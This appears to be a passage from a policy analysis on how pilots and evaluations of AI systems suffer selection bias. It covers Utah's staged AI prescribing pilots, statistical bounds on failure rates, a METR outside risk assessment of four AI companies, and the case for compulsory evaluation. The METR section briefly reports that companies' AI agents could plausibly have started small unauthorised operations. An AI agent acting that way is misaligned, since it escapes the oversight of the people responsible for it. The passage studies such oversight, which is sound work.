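The second requirement is the hardest to meet. Allcott had detailed household records for Opower's first ten sites, and the forecasts based on them were still too high. Singapore's pilot does not meet the first requirement for outsiders, because participants do not publish their scores. Readers often lack even basic information about how sites were selected. Vaganay found that only about four in ten of the British evaluations reported which variables guided the choice.

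Checking whether reweighting has worked requires knowing the right answer for the whole population. *Estimates of External Bias in Impact Evaluations that Select Sites Purposively* (Bell, Orr and colleagues, 2012) used data on every school district in 15 states to calculate a benchmark for the effect of Reading First, a US school programme, and then measured the bias from hand-picked districts against it. A government could similarly require one simple measurement from all its agencies, then check whether reweighted results from the volunteers matched the overall figure.

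### Expanding in stages

Utah's acne pilot starts with an easy case under close supervision and loosens the supervision as evidence accumulates. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) sets out three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Doctor's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approves each prescription before it reaches the patient |
| 2 | Roughly the next 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
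| 3 | Everyone after that | Reviews a sample of prescriptions each week |

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which patients sign up for an app with a subscription starting at $4.99 a month, upload photographs of their faces and answer questions about their health. The AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance. It does not treat children or severe acne, and anyone who needs a non-topical drug goes to Nolla's clinicians. The pilot is due to end on 5 October 2027.

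A simple calculation shows how much a clean result would prove. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If there are no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% with 100 cases and about 0.6% with 500. The true rate could be far lower, but this few cases can't rule out rates up to the bound. Among 100,000 patients, a rate of 0.6% would still mean 600 failures.

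The meaning of the bound depends on what counts as a failure. Nolla reports that clinicians agree with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations. If they disagreed with 4%, the chance of no disagreements in 100 patients would be less than 2%. A record of no failures is therefore plausible only if failure means a serious error, and the state and the company need to agree on what counts as serious before they start counting.

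The upper bound also depends on how many serious errors the reviewers notice. Fadul, one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, also advises the company. If the reviewers noticed only half of the serious errors, a clean record in 100 cases would leave an upper bound of about 6%, not 3%. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows for some outside checks. It lets Nolla share data with state-vetted auditors, with identifying details removed from individual records.

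The third stage gives much less protection against a sudden change. Suppose doctors check 20 prescriptions a week and a software update raises the rate of serious errors to 1%. Each week's sample has an 82% chance of containing no serious errors, and after ten weeks there is still a 13% chance that the doctors will have seen none.

### Which patients and drugs the bound covers

The bound applies only to patients and treatments similar to those already tested. If 20 of the first 100 patients had dark skin (an invented figure), a clean record would leave an upper bound of about 14% for them. The company hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13 and is exploring prescriptions for birth control. Fadul also sees promise in treating influenza and urinary tract infections. Results from adults with acne would provide little evidence about any of these, so each new use would need its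 own first stage, as would a major change to the AI.

An earlier Utah pilot took this into account. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for hypertension, diabetes and depression. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes live review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) gives the first limit as 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs. A separate limit for each group is better because 250 correct renewals of blood pressure drugs are weak evidence about antidepressants.

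Doctronic's results also show why regulators need to keep checking during a pilot. In January 2026, early in the pilot, a state spokesperson told Axios that, according to Doctronic's data, the AI's recommendations had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* later reported that doctors agreed with only 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months. The two figures may not measure the same thing, the five-month sample was small, and the reviewers were the company's own doctors. Even so, a regulator relying on the first figure would have expected far fewer disagreements. The state has since begun an independent review.

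Expanding in stages takes time and doctors' labour, and it does not remove selection bias. Companies apply to join, and Nolla's agreement requires it to have the expertise and money to run its system responsibly. The state also chose a modest task for Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes renewals as "safe, routine requests". Nolla's agreement does guard against one kind of overreading, since it is explicitly not a state endorsement and the company may not advertise it as one.

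On 24 November 2026, seven weeks after Nolla's launch, Utah's AI office posted a draft law on clinical AI for comment, as Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports. The draft distinguishes systems that wait for a clinician's decision, systems that act first under an approved protocol, and systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. Evidence from acne treatments and routine renewals covers only a small part of what such a law would govern. But the draft would leave companies open to malpractice claims, a protection that does not depend on whether the pilots were representative.

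### Assessing a whole company at set intervals

Anthropic's Risk Reports already cover the whole company at regular intervals, but Anthropic writes them itself. METR tried out an outside version with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, agreed with it which private information could become public, and then published a joint report. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but could not have made them hard to stop.

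Anthropic had chosen Claude Opus 4 for its own pilot partly because it knew the model well. METR's terms gave companies less room to choose a model this way, since they covered each company's strongest models, whether or not they were public. The companies also had no right to approve the joint report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor corrections and additions in response.

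METR let each company leave without public notice until the company approved the use of its private information. There is no sign that any company did leave. But silent exit can bias what gets published, because a company learns what the assessors have found before deciding whether to stay.

In an invented example, 20 companies join an assessment and ten of them have a serious problem. Five of those ten leave, and all the other companies stay. The published report covers the remaining 15 companies, five of which have a serious problem. Readers see a rate of 33% when the true rate is 50%, although every published finding is correct.

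Publishing the number of departures would help even if the companies stayed anonymous. Readers who knew that five of the 20 had left could work out that between five and ten, or 25% to 50%, had a serious problem. They cannot calculate this range if companies leave silently. But some companies might not have joined without the option to leave, and METR was asking for unusually deep access with no established process to follow.

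Redaction can have a similar effect within a report. Companies could remove or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR noted a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It disclosed that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a specific note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced these decisions. Readers can therefore trust the overall conclusion more than the absence of bad news about any one company.

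Other biases would remain even with full publication. All four participants were large US companies, so the findings may not apply to smaller developers or to those in other countries. The evidence was also uneven because it included a separate exercise in which testers worked inside Anthropic to probe its defences, and the other three companies had no equivalent. A company that knows the dates in advance can also prepare for them. A regulator could reduce that problem by choosing some dates at random.

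METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The exercise takes considerable effort, since staff at every company had to spend time on it. Models also change so quickly that each assessment soon goes out of date.

### Compulsory and independent evaluation

Organizations can refuse to take part or leave silently because participation is voluntary. METR wants the whole industry to adopt regular outside assessments of the risks from AI that developers use internally. Ho and colleagues argue that evaluation should be a continuing legal duty, and that US laws on government performance, evidence and procurement already provide much of the authority for it. They see independence and funding as the main institutional obstacles.

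Without a duty to evaluate, even capable organisations may learn little from their trials. Ho and colleagues describe a leading law firm that spent more than a year testing an AI legal assistant, apparently without rigorous measures of whether it improved productivity or profits. They also cite a 2025 survey in which 41% of US federal agencies were running small AI pilots but only 8% were seeing results from mature programmes. Many agencies will therefore have to rely on pilots when they decide whether to expand their use of AI.

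Before deploying a high-impact system, US agencies must test it in conditions that reflect real use and complete an impact assessment, which an independent reviewer inside the agency must examine. They must also monitor the system afterwards. These rules leave less room for choosing favourable cases, but the reviewer still works for the agency that wants to use the system.

Requiring companies to take part also has drawbacks. METR's pilot relied on substantial effort from staff at the four companies, and a company that takes part only because the law requires it may hand over the minimum. Small developers would also find the work harder to afford.

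Agencies also often decide for themselves which of their systems a legal duty covers. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, classified almost all of its AI as not high-impact. Independent reviewers could check a random sample of those systems to see how many should have been classified as high-impact.
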